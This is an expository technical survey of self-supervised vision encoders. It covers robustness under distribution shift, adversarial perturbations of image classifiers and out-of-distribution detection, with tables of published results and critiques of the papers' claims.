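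Suppose each input consists of two numbers, a and b, and the target is 2(a + b). The pretrained encoder already computes the right feature, a + b, but b is 0 in all the labelled training data. A linear probe learns a head weight of 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from a head weight of 0 increases both the head weight and the encoder's weight on a. With very small steps, the difference between their squares stays constant, so training stops at a head weight of 1.25 and an encoder weight of 1.60, whose product is 2. The encoder's weight on b is still 1, so for the input a = 0, b = 1, the fine-tuned model predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

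In the logistic regression model studied by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning also leaves the weights for unseen directions at their pretrained values, which can help under distribution shift. That model has only one layer, so it has no separate head that could change and no longer match the preserved weights.

The general theorem gives a lower bound on the error under shift:

√(error) ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

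Here k is the number of features, w* is the true weight vector, and ε bounds the error in the pretrained encoder. The number σ is larger if the new inputs vary substantially in every direction, and c measures how much the pretrained features depend on directions missing from the training data. The remaining term, φ, measures how badly the initial head v₀ matches the ideal head v*:

φ² = | (v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)² |

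The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early can't avoid the problem in this model. If the encoder is poor, ε can make the right-hand side negative, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Kumar and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning does better than linear probing on ordinary test data when the pretrained features are imperfect, because a linear probe can't improve them.

### Training the head first

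The theorem suggests making φ small before changing the encoder, so Kumar and colleagues first train a linear probe and then fine-tune the whole network from that head. In the example above, the head weight would already be 2, leaving no error for fine-tuning to correct. They prove that the method works when the pretrained features are perfect, but the linear probe alone would be enough in that case, so the support for using the method on real encoders comes from experiments.

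| Training data → test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30: new subtypes of 30 categories | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17: new subtypes of 17 animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet: sketches → photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
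| FMoW: North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet → four shifted sets (mean) | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Mean of all ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The two-stage method beat ordinary fine-tuning on every shift in the table and also had the highest average accuracy on ordinary test images, at 85.7%. Training the linear head adds little computation. On Entity-30, the method was 0.9 points behind the linear probe, which is within the uncertainty of the runs. None of these heads were trained on images from the new distribution, unlike the retrained heads that Shi and colleagues used to measure head bias.

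The advantage of linear probing over fine-tuning comes mostly from a few tests. More than half of the average gap comes from the four ImageNet tests, all of which used CLIP, which learned from captions. Most of the rest comes from DomainNet, where the linear probe was also better on ordinary test images, perhaps because the training set was small. On STL-10, Entity-30, Living-17 and FMoW, linear probing was 2.5 to 4.6 points better. The encoders outside the ImageNet tests were ResNet-50s pretrained with MoCo-v2, CLIP or a version of MoCo for satellite images. The experiments therefore support the theory for good encoders in general, but the largest effects are not evidence about self-supervised encoders.

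Other tests mostly agreed with the theory. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely imitate the original datasets. It also did better on Living-17, 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues replaced MoCo-v2 with a weaker MoCo-v1 encoder. Fine-tuning still did worse, with 61.3% against 67.1%, even when they used accuracy on the shifted images themselves to choose when to stop training.

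Direct measurements of distortion are less decisive. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, as one might expect when both sets contain photographs of animals. Training the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

Szczecina and colleagues found that fine-tuning the published DINOv2 model on wrong labels did similar harm, but they didn't test whether training the head first would have helped. Kumar and colleagues also mention concurrent work that averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, another way to keep some of the pretrained features.

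### Which layer works best under shift?

A linear probe normally uses the output of the last layer, but an earlier layer can work better. Gidaris and colleagues found this for rotation prediction, where the last layers had specialised in the pretraining task. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 vision transformers with almost 90,000 linear probes. The models were supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2 models, the last of which learn by predicting a sequence piece by piece.

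They probed the outputs of eight components in each layer, the last being the layer's own output, and averaged the features over all patches of an image. To create a distribution shift, they trained heads on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with five types of corruption at three severities. As the corruption became more severe, the best features came from earlier layers, and their advantage over the last layer's output grew.

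The choice of layer and component mattered least for DINOv3. Among versions with 307 million parameters, the best combination improved accuracy on images with speckle noise by 3.5 points for the supervised ViT, 4.4 for AIMv2, 2.0 for DINOv2 and only 0.5 for DINOv3. DINOv3 was also the most accurate of the four with the standard features, at 88.4%. Odonnat and colleagues found smaller gains in models that had processed more data during pretraining, but these models also differ in architecture, objective and data quality.

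These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best location by its accuracy on the test images. They also tried a fixed location, the activations inside the last layer's feedforward network, just before its final linear step. This raised average accuracy over 18 datasets by 2.3 points for the supervised ViT, 1.3 for DINOv2, 0.7 for AIMv2 and 0.4 for DINOv3, again comparing versions of the same size. But on contrast changes, motion blur and speckle noise, it changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.2 points, so most of the benefit came from other datasets. The gains were more reliable on the DomainNet and WILDS datasets, where the fixed location helped in 89.3% of comparisons, by 1.8 points on average.

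Fine-tuning changes which layer gives the highest accuracy. When the new task's images differed greatly from the pretraining images, accuracy peaked in the middle layers before fine-tuning but rose steadily towards the last layers afterward. There is therefore more reason to try earlier layers with a frozen encoder than with a fine-tuned one. The comparison doesn't show which layer of a fine-tuned model would work best if the image distribution shifted again.

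### Attacks on frozen encoders

Adversarial perturbations test a different kind of robustness, and the evidence for a self-supervised advantage is mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Self Supervised Learning Features* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2025) reports that contrastive features resist these perturbations better than supervised ones. The broadest comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025), covers attacks on seven self-supervised ResNet-50s and one supervised ResNet-50, all pretrained on ImageNet.

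The table gives average accuracy over 34 attacks: 18 *instance attacks*, which compute a separate perturbation for each image, and 16 *universal attacks*, which apply one perturbation to every image. Its last two columns cover nine other datasets, including both CIFAR sets and datasets of aircraft, cars, flowers and pets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Nine datasets, linear probe, attacked | Nine datasets, fine-tuned, attacked |
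|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 40.3% | 51.7% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 36.6% | 49.5% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 37.8% | 48.1% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 31.2% | 47.6% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 35.6% | 47.7% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 32.4% | 46.6% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 45.4% |

On ImageNet, DINO, SwAV and SimCLR were all less accurate under attack than the supervised model, so Çağatan and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the self-supervised models were consistently more robust. SimCLR's relative drop was slightly smaller than the supervised model's, at 53% against 55%, but only because its clean accuracy was so low. Against instance attacks alone, the supervised model beat these three by 3.5 to 4.8 points.

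The averages also combine attacks of very different strength. An attack that changes a single pixel left the supervised model 73.3% accurate, close to its clean accuracy. A PGD attack with a budget of 0.25, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255, reduced the supervised model's accuracy to 35.3% and MoCo-v3's to 42.4%. With a budget of 1, no model exceeded 1.5%, and two other attacks left every model at or near zero. An attacker who could choose the method would therefore defeat all eight models almost every time, so none is robust in the worst case. The differences in the table only show how well the models resist weaker attacks.

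Training length could explain much of MoCo-v3's lead. The version in the table trained for 1,000 epochs. A version that trained for 100 reached 35.7% under attack, only 1.2 points above the supervised model, though its clean accuracy was also lower, at 68.9%. SwAV improved from 28.4% to 32.6% as its training grew from 100 to 800 epochs. Without a supervised network trained for as long, the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of training length.

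The type of network also matters. Changing DINO from a ResNet to a vision transformer of similar size raised its accuracy under attack from 34.2% to 41.7%, but the same change lowered MoCo-v3's from 40.5% to 28.5%. MoCo-v3 was therefore the best method among the ResNets but the weaker of the two transformers. The study included no supervised transformer.

One earlier theory was that contrastive learning makes models vulnerable by spreading features evenly over a sphere and pushing apart images that belong together. Çağatan and colleagues' results don't fit this theory, since MoCo-v3 uses a contrastive loss and was the most robust ResNet, while DINO uses no negatives and did poorly. They attribute the differences to the networks on top of the encoder, because the relative drop fell from 71% for MoCo-v1 to 52% for MoCo-v2, which added a larger projection head, and to 46% for MoCo-v3, which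 added a prediction head. The versions also differ in augmentation and batch size, among other things. BYOL trained with only cropping and colour changes had a drop of 54%, compared with 48% for the standard version, so augmentation may explain part of the trend.

### Attacks after fine-tuning

With linear probes on the nine other datasets, all seven self-supervised encoders were more accurate under attack than the supervised one, by 5.0 points on average. Part of this lead reflects better overall accuracy, since six of the seven were also more accurate on clean images. The exception, SimCLR, was less accurate than the supervised encoder on clean images (73.1% vs. 74.6%) but more accurate under attack (33.0% vs. 31.2%).

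After fine-tuning, the self-supervised encoders' average lead over the supervised one shrank to about half a point. MoCo-v3 stayed 4.0 points ahead and BYOL 1.9, while SwAV and SimCLR fell behind. Fine-tuning raised every encoder's accuracy under attack, but the supervised encoder gained the most, at 16.5 points.

The study is inconsistent about how well the advantage survives fine-tuning. Its introduction says that the advantage transfers effectively through both linear probing and fine-tuning, but its abstract says that fine-tuning narrows the gap considerably. The averages support the abstract, though some don't match the separate averages for instance and universal attacks from which they should follow. Recalculating from those separate averages puts Barlow Twins, DINO and VICReg within 0.1 points of the supervised model.

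Even the recalculated figures need caution. For eight of the nine fine-tuned datasets, the detailed tables list the same instance-attack results as for linear probes on aircraft, so readers can't check the instance-attack averages from the published numbers. This is probably a copying error, because the repeated values don't produce the averages printed below them.

A frozen encoder's robustness may be a poor predictor of the fine-tuned model's robustness. Under a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder kept 42.8% accuracy with a linear probe and SwAV only 19.4%. After fine-tuning, SwAV kept 79.9% and the supervised encoder 62.3%. Çağatan and colleagues found that vulnerability to universal perturbations on ImageNet still predicted vulnerability after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the eight models. The correlation was only 0.12 for attacks computed separately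 for each image.

### Segmentation and detection

In segmentation, the pretrained encoder supplies features to a larger network that labels every pixel. Çağatan and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100% is perfect. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, attacks reduced the score of the supervised model with a frozen encoder from 74.2% to 16.5%. The self-supervised models scored 75.6% to 77.9% without attacks and 18.8% to 20.5% under attack, a lead of only 2.3 to 4.0 points over the supervised model. On street scenes from Cityscapes, only DINO and SwAV did better than the supervised model under attack.

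Training the encoder on Pascal VOC along with the rest of the network reversed the order. Under attack, the supervised model scored 18.7% and the others scored between 12.0% and 16.7%. The comparison isn't fair, however, because Çağatan and colleagues had trouble reproducing the supervised model and used a standard published one instead.

They conclude that the advantage also diminishes in object detection, but their results favour self-supervision more than that conclusion suggests. On COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, all seven self-supervised encoders did better under attack than the supervised one, with average precision of 12.8% to 18.8% compared with 12.3%. On a smaller dataset for detecting people, only four of the seven did better when the encoders were frozen, but all seven did when the encoders were trained further, at 14.6% to 22.7% compared with 9.9%. Further training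 therefore doesn't always remove the advantage, though this last result comes from one small dataset.

### Adversarial contrastive pretraining

None of the encoders in these comparisons had trained against attacks. Adversarial training, the defence to which Hendrycks and colleagues added rotation prediction, normally needs labels because it looks for perturbations that increase the classification loss. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced RoCL, which perturbs an image to increase the contrastive loss instead. If v₁ and v₂ are two views of an image and b is the attacker's budget, training aims for

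min over encoder weights of E [ max over ‖δ‖ < b of ℓ(v₁ + δ, v₂) ]

The inner step looks for a small perturbation δ that makes the first view resemble other images more than its own partner. The outer step trains the encoder to match the two views despite the perturbation. For example, at a temperature of 0.5, the loss is 0.31 for a view whose similarity is 0.9 to its partner, 0.1 to one negative and 0.0 to another. If an attack lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.3 and raises the similarity to the first negative to 0.7, the loss rises to 1.33. To reduce it, the encoder has to learn features that such perturbations change less.

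*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) developed a similar method, ACL, to pretrain models before fine-tuning them with labels. It keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, whose features can have quite different distributions. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023), ACL made the resulting classifiers more robust to both attacks and common corruptions than ordinary contrastive pretraining did.

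Combining the two goals in one loss makes pretraining very slow, because every training step requires a new attack. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) argues that treating clean and attacked views symmetrically can also create a conflict, since the loss moves the clean view's features towards the attacked view's as well as the reverse.

*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022) introduces DeACL, which separates learning features from making them robust. It first pretrains an encoder without attacks, then uses adversarial training to teach a second encoder to reproduce the first one's features. The first encoder provides a fixed target for each image, so the second stage needs no labels either. DeACL was more robust than the earlier single-stage methods and needed much less computation.

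The evidence is less settled on how these methods compare with supervised adversarial training. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RoCL trained without labels reached accuracy comparable to that of TRADES, a supervised defence, and adversarial fine-tuning with labels gave stronger robustness. Çağatan and colleagues reviewed the later literature and concluded that self-supervised adversarial training still doesn't match supervised methods. One proposed reason is that contrastive learning's strong augmentations interfere with adversarial training. DynACL, a later variant, therefore changes the augmentation strength during pretraining, and its developers reported results comparable to supervised training.

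*Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023) cites evidence that the robustness of adversarial contrastive learning relies on fine-tuning, so robust pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier. Most of this work used small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and only one or two kinds of attack, so its value for large encoders is uncertain.

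## Can self-supervised models detect images unlike their training data?

Self-supervised models are good at detecting images that differ greatly from their training data, and some do it better than supervised classifiers. Images from new classes that resemble the training classes are harder to detect, and training with labels usually still helps with these. Detection performance also depends on the score computed from the model's features, sometimes as much as on the training objective.

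### Rotation loss as an anomaly score

A network trained to predict rotations tends to be more accurate on images like those in its training set, so its rotation loss on a new image can serve as an anomaly score. Suppose the network's probabilities for the correct rotation at the four angles are 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.8 for one image and 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 for another. The mean losses are 0.18 and 0.83, so the second image looks more anomalous.

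Hendrycks and colleagues tested this score in their 2019 work on rotation prediction. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the auxiliary rotation loss and combined the rotation score with one based on the class probabilities. The baseline used only a classifier's confidence. The table shows results for six of the eight OOD sets and the mean of all eight.

| OOD images | AUROC: confidence | AUROC: with rotation | False positives: confidence | False positives: with rotation |
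|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3% | 99.0% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Places | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 88.5% | 93.2% | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Mean of eight sets | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

False positive rates are measured at a 95% true positive rate. Textures show the largest improvement, probably because their rotation is hard to predict. CIFAR-100 shows almost no improvement in false positives, although its AUROC rose by 3.7 points. Its images are small, mostly upright photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, and a network that can tell whether a horse is upright can probably do the same for a camel. The experiment changed both the training loss and the detection score, so it doesn't show how much each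 contributed.

The formula printed in the paper can't be right as an anomaly score. It reads

KL[ U ‖ p(y|x) ] + L_rot(x)

Here p(y|x) is the classifier's set of class probabilities, and U gives every class the same probability. The KL divergence measures how far the prediction is from U. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as the prediction becomes more confident, so it is normally higher for familiar images. The rotation loss L_rot is higher for unfamiliar images, so the two terms change in opposite directions.

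For example, suppose the classifier gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each for a familiar image, but 0.55 and 0.05 for an unfamiliar one. The KL terms are 1.85 and 0.45. With rotation losses of 0.18 and 0.83, the printed formula gives 2.03 for the familiar image and 1.28 for the unfamiliar one, though the unfamiliar image should score higher. Subtracting the KL term from the rotation loss corrects the order, giving −1.67 and 0.38. The strong results suggest that the experiments used consistent signs and that the printed formula has a sign error.

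### Training on a single class

A harder test trains the model on only one class, such as horses, and treats the other nine CIFAR-10 classes as OOD. An ordinary classifier has nothing to learn because every image has the same label. Hendrycks and colleagues rotated each image to one of four angles and shifted it by −8, 0 or 8 pixels in each direction, then trained a network with three heads to predict the rotation, the vertical shift and the horizontal shift. At test time, they added up the probabilities the network gave to the correct answers over all 36 combinations. A low sum indicates an anomaly, although the paper's formula again omits the minus sign that an anomaly score needs.

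The self-supervised method's mean AUROC over the ten classes was 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a supervised detector. Here, "supervised" means that the detector learned to separate the one class from a large, varied collection of other images, with all CIFAR images removed. This technique, called *outlier exposure*, uses more data than the self-supervised method but no labels for the nine test classes. The self-supervised method was better on eight of the ten classes, worse on frogs, and much worse on aeroplanes (77.5% against 87.6%). Sun and colleagues had also found that learning to predict rotation did not help with aeroplanes. Using both techniques together raised the mean to 95.6%.

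The choice of self-supervised task made a large difference. Predicting rotation without the shifts gave 83.3%, while Deep InfoMax, which trains features to retain as much information about the image as possible, reached only 57.9%. That was slightly below the 58.8% of an older method applied directly to the pixels. Evidently, features can retain a lot of information about an image without providing a useful anomaly score.

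On 30 ImageNet classes, the self-supervised method scored 85.7% and the supervised detector 56.1%, but much of that gap came from changes to the network. Rotation prediction with a standard ResNet-18 reached 65.3%, and adding shifts raised this to 77.9%. With self-attention, which helps a network compare distant parts of an image, rotation prediction reached 81.6% without shifts. No supervised detector with self-attention was tested, so 77.9% against 56.1% is a fairer measure of the advantage of self-supervision.

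### Contrastive learning with rotated negatives

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, adapted contrastive learning to OOD detection. SimCLR teaches an encoder to tell training images apart, but a detector has to tell training images from everything else. CSI therefore uses rotated copies of the training images as stand-ins for OOD images:

1. Take a batch of N images and rotate each one by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gives 4N images.
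2. Make two views of each of these with SimCLR's usual crops and colour changes.
3. Apply the contrastive loss. Two views of the same rotated copy form a positive pair, and all other views are negatives, including differently rotated copies of the same photograph.
4. Train a linear classifier on the encoder's features to predict the rotation, and add its loss to the contrastive loss with equal weight.

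After training, the basic score for a test image x is

s(x) = max_m sim( z(x_m), z(x) ) · ‖z(x)‖

The score multiplies the cosine similarity between the test image and the nearest training image x_m by the length of the test image's feature vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, but Tack and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have longer vectors, which they attribute to the contrastive loss. An image with a similarity of 0.9 and a length of 20 scores 18, while one with a similarity of 0.7 and a length of 12 scores 8.4 and looks more anomalous.

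To compute the full score, CSI repeats this calculation for all four rotations of the test image, comparing each with training images rotated by the same angle. It also adds the rotation classifier's output for the correct angle. By default, it then averages the result over several random crops and colour changes of the test image.

When trained on a single class, CSI raised the best earlier self-supervised AUROC from 90.1% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.7% to 91.6% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, AUROC rose from 79.8% to 89.6%. Rotation prediction with outlier exposure scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10, at 95.6%, but unlike CSI, it uses outside images.

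Tack and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on one-class CIFAR-10.

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 87.9% |
| SimCLR, with rotation as an ordinary augmentation | 76.5% |
| Rotation prediction only | 88.6% |
| SimCLR, with rotated copies as negatives | 91.6% |
| Rotated negatives and rotation prediction (CSI) | 94.3% |

Using rotation as an ordinary augmentation, which teaches the encoder to ignore it, lowered AUROC by 11.4 points, while using rotated images as negatives raised AUROC by 3.7 points. CSI's gain comes more from its training than from its elaborate score, since the fully trained encoder already reached 91.3% with the basic score on a single view of each test image.

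CSI's changes to SimCLR made the features better for detection but not for classification. Linear probes on CIFAR-10 were 90.5% accurate with SimCLR features and 90.2% with CSI features, so an encoder's accuracy on the training classes can't show how well it will detect images from other classes.

The best change to use depends on the dataset. To choose one, Tack and colleagues measured how easily an ordinary SimCLR model could distinguish changed images from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was highest for rotation, at 85.2%, followed by rearranging parts of the image, at 83.8%. These two changes also improved detection the most when used to create negatives. On a texture dataset, rotated negatives made detection worse because a rotated texture still looks like an ordinary texture, while negatives with added noise improved it.

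Tack and colleagues also found that some common test sets are too easy. Incorrect resizing had left artefacts in widely used small versions of LSUN and ImageNet. A detector can recognise these artefacts regardless of what the pictures show. With correctly resized LSUN images, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3%, and the AUROC of a detector based on rotations and shifts fell from 92.8% to 81.6%. Older results on these sets may therefore overstate how well detectors recognise unfamiliar scenes.

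### Do labels still help?

Tack and colleagues also built a version of CSI that uses class labels. It treats images as positives if they share both a class and a rotation. It then scores new images by the classifier's confidence, averaging its predictions over the four rotations. The table compares the AUROC of both versions with that of an ordinary supervised classifier.

| Training data → OOD images | Ordinary supervised | CSI without labels | CSI with labels |
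|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 88.6% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 85.8% | 89.2% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet-30 → textures | 90.1% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| ImageNet-30 → food | 79.8% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-30 → pets | 95.0% | 85.2% | 97.4% |
| ImageNet-30 → places | 90.5% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

Training CSI with labels made little difference for textures and food but added 12.2 points for pets and 15.7 for places. The ordinary classifier also beat unlabelled CSI on pets and places. The two versions of CSI use different scores, so the differences between them don't come from the labels alone.

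Other methods also combine labels with contrastive learning. Winkens and colleagues (2020) added a contrastive loss to the classification loss, with an adjustable weight between them. *SSD* (2021) points out that the best weight may differ between datasets, and avoids the problem by using the labels in the contrastive loss itself. It also reports that a few known OOD images improve detection if the method can reliably estimate the mean and covariance of their features from so few examples.

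Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, separated the use of labels in training from their use in scoring. They trained the same type of network, a ResNet-50, with ordinary supervision, with MoCo and with supervised contrastive learning. Their label-based score was the *Mahalanobis distance*. If μ is the mean feature vector of a class and Σ the covariance of its features, the squared distance of a feature vector z from that class is

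d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from a class mean, relative to how much those features normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An image that differs from the mean only by 3 units on the first feature has a distance of 1, while one that differs only by 1.5 units on the second has a distance of 3. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class.

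The label-free alternative was *kernel density estimation*, which gives an image a high familiarity score if many training images have similar features. The last column of the table uses this score, and the others use the Mahalanobis distance.

| Training data → OOD images | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | MoCo | MoCo, label-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → handwritten digits | 93.1% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 46.2% |
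| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 89.1% | 95.0% | 90.8% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 90.2% | 78.4% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 85.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 73.1% | 74.6% | 61.4% | 56.9% |

With the Mahalanobis distance, MoCo was competitive on most unrelated images but clearly worse than both supervised methods at telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart. MoCo could also fail on unrelated images. An encoder trained on CIFAR-100 scored 39.8% on handwritten digits, which is worse than guessing.

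Keshtmand and colleagues measured how similar two datasets are using a method from Winkens and colleagues, based on how often classifiers mistake out-of-distribution images for one of the training classes. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the average probability of a given class was between 0.8% and 2.9% for CIFAR-100 images, but below 0.2% for images of house numbers. They chose the boundary between similar and unrelated datasets by hand.

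With the label-free score, MoCo did worst on every pair of datasets that Keshtmand and colleagues tested. They suggest that MoCo doesn't group the training images closely enough. This fits the contrastive loss's tendency to spread features evenly over a sphere. If the training images' features are about equally dense everywhere, a density estimate is of little use for detecting unfamiliar images.

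Without labels, CSI scored 89.2% on distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, while MoCo with density estimation scored 57.6%. CSI trained with rotated images as negatives and used vector length in its score, whereas Keshtmand and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1. The poor MoCo results therefore show a weakness of one combination of training and scoring, not of label-free detection in general.

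### When pretraining includes the "unfamiliar" classes

The detectors described so far learned mainly from in-distribution data. Many current systems instead reuse an encoder pretrained on a much larger collection, which may include the classes they are supposed to flag. For example, guitars are OOD for a classifier of ten animals and vehicles, but its encoder may have trained on thousands of photographs of them.

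In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on CIFAR-10, using encoders pretrained on ImageNet, and used confidence to detect images from outside CIFAR-10. Some of these images came from CIFAR-100, whose low-resolution pictures look quite different from the pretraining data. Others came from 30 ImageNet classes that the encoders had already been trained on.

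| Encoder | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 90.7% | 88.3% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 92.2% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 91.9% | 85.0% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Small ViT, supervised | 92.5% | 90.7% | 98.2% |
| Small ViT, iBOT | 93.8% | 87.5% | 80.7% |
| Small ViT, DINO | 92.3% | 86.1% | 80.0% |

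The supervised encoders were 2 to 5 points better on CIFAR-100, but 10 to 26 points better on the ImageNet classes. Lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't explain the gap, since BYOL, SwAV and iBOT were all more accurate than their supervised counterparts. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, MoCo v2 scored 49.2% on the ImageNet classes, no better than guessing.

Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the encoders arrange the ImageNet classes. Supervised pretraining places all images of guitars close together, away from other classes, so they are unlikely to fall in the region that a linear probe assigns to cats. A self-supervised encoder scatters them more widely, and some end up in that region.

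The supervised encoders had learned from labels for the same classes that the test treats as unfamiliar, an advantage they would lack with new classes. They also used recent training recipes, which may account for part of the difference. With CIFAR-100 as training data, both self-supervised transformers were 3 to 6 points better than the supervised one on two sets of low-resolution scenes, which don't resemble the pretraining images.

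The type of score also mattered. A detector called DICE raised SwAV's AUROC on the ImageNet classes from 81.1% to 98.6%, just behind the supervised encoder's 99.7%. MoCo v2 improved from 69.4% to 86.8% but stayed far behind. Miyai and colleagues recommend ignoring the linear probe and measuring how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training images, because a guitar whose features fall on the cat side of the boundary can still be far from every cat.

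### Nearest-neighbour scores on frozen encoders

Detecting unfamiliar images by their distance to the nearest training images works well with DINOv2. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared frozen vision transformers of the same size, using ImageNet as the familiar data. They used this distance score for DINO, DINOv2 and MAE. For the caption-trained models, they reported the best of four scores, which should have favoured those models.

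DINOv2 still led by a wide margin. Its false positive rate, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and a texture dataset, was 29.3% in the paper's text but 28.3% in its main table. The rate for SigCLIP, one of the caption-trained models, was 54.2%. On two sets meant to be especially hard, ImageNet-O and NINCO, the rates were 8.9% and 77.2%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DINOv2's lead to its combination of masked prediction and agreement between views, but the comparison doesn't test this explanation. MAE also learns from masked patches and did much worse, but nearest-neighbour scores are poorly suited to its features. DINOv2's large, curated training collection may also have included images similar to those in ImageNet-O, which could explain why DINOv2 did better on the supposedly hard sets than on ordinary photographs of places.

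The same encoder gave very different false positive rates with different scores.

| Score on DINOv2 | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 25.0% | 57.1% | 53.7% | 48.8% | 48.1% |
| Energy (from all class scores) | 28.5% | 65.9% | 61.5% | 53.3% | 52.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.7% | 43.3% | 36.4% | 28.0% | 28.3% |

Using nearest neighbours instead of confidence to detect unfamiliar images lowered the mean error rate by about 20 points with the same encoder, but the detector still misjudged 43.3% of the relevant images for Places. The mean error rate was lower, at 13.4%, when only 100 ImageNet classes served as familiar data, presumably because fewer classes leave more room between them.

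Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet labels made detection worse on three of the four OOD sets, much as fine-tuning can reduce accuracy under distribution shift. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by dividing the classes into groups of similar ones and giving each group its own copy of the encoder's last block. When blending pairs of training images, they also used milder blends for classes that the encoder already separates well. Together these changes reduced the mean false positive rate to 17.0%, so labels can still improve a strong self-supervised encoder.

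Later encoders do even better on some benchmarks. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests frozen encoders with a version of the Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels. The mean AUROC over nine detection tasks was 97.5% for the base-sized DINOv2 model and 99.0% for the base-sized DINOv3. A method that needs more compute, because it passes each image through the encoder twice, did slightly worse with both.

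Seven of the nine tasks are too easy to distinguish the models, since both scored at least 99.7% on them. DINOv3's higher mean comes from one task, on which AUROC rose from 82.9% to 99.0%. On the other hard task, it fell from 95.2% to 92.3%. Scores on that task increased with model size, from 86.4% for the small version of DINOv3 to 92.3% for the base version and 97.0% for the large version.

These results contrast sharply with the failure of label-free scoring for MoCo. The DINO models were trained on much larger and more varied collections, which may have helped them learn features that separate the familiar images from many other kinds. But such collections are also more likely to include images like those in the OOD sets, so high scores on public datasets may overstate how well these encoders detect truly new kinds of images.

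### Do detectors answer the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores can't fully solve the problem. Confidence measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign, and feature distances measure whether the encoder represents the image in an unusual way. Neither necessarily shows whether the image comes from a different distribution, which is what a detector should determine.

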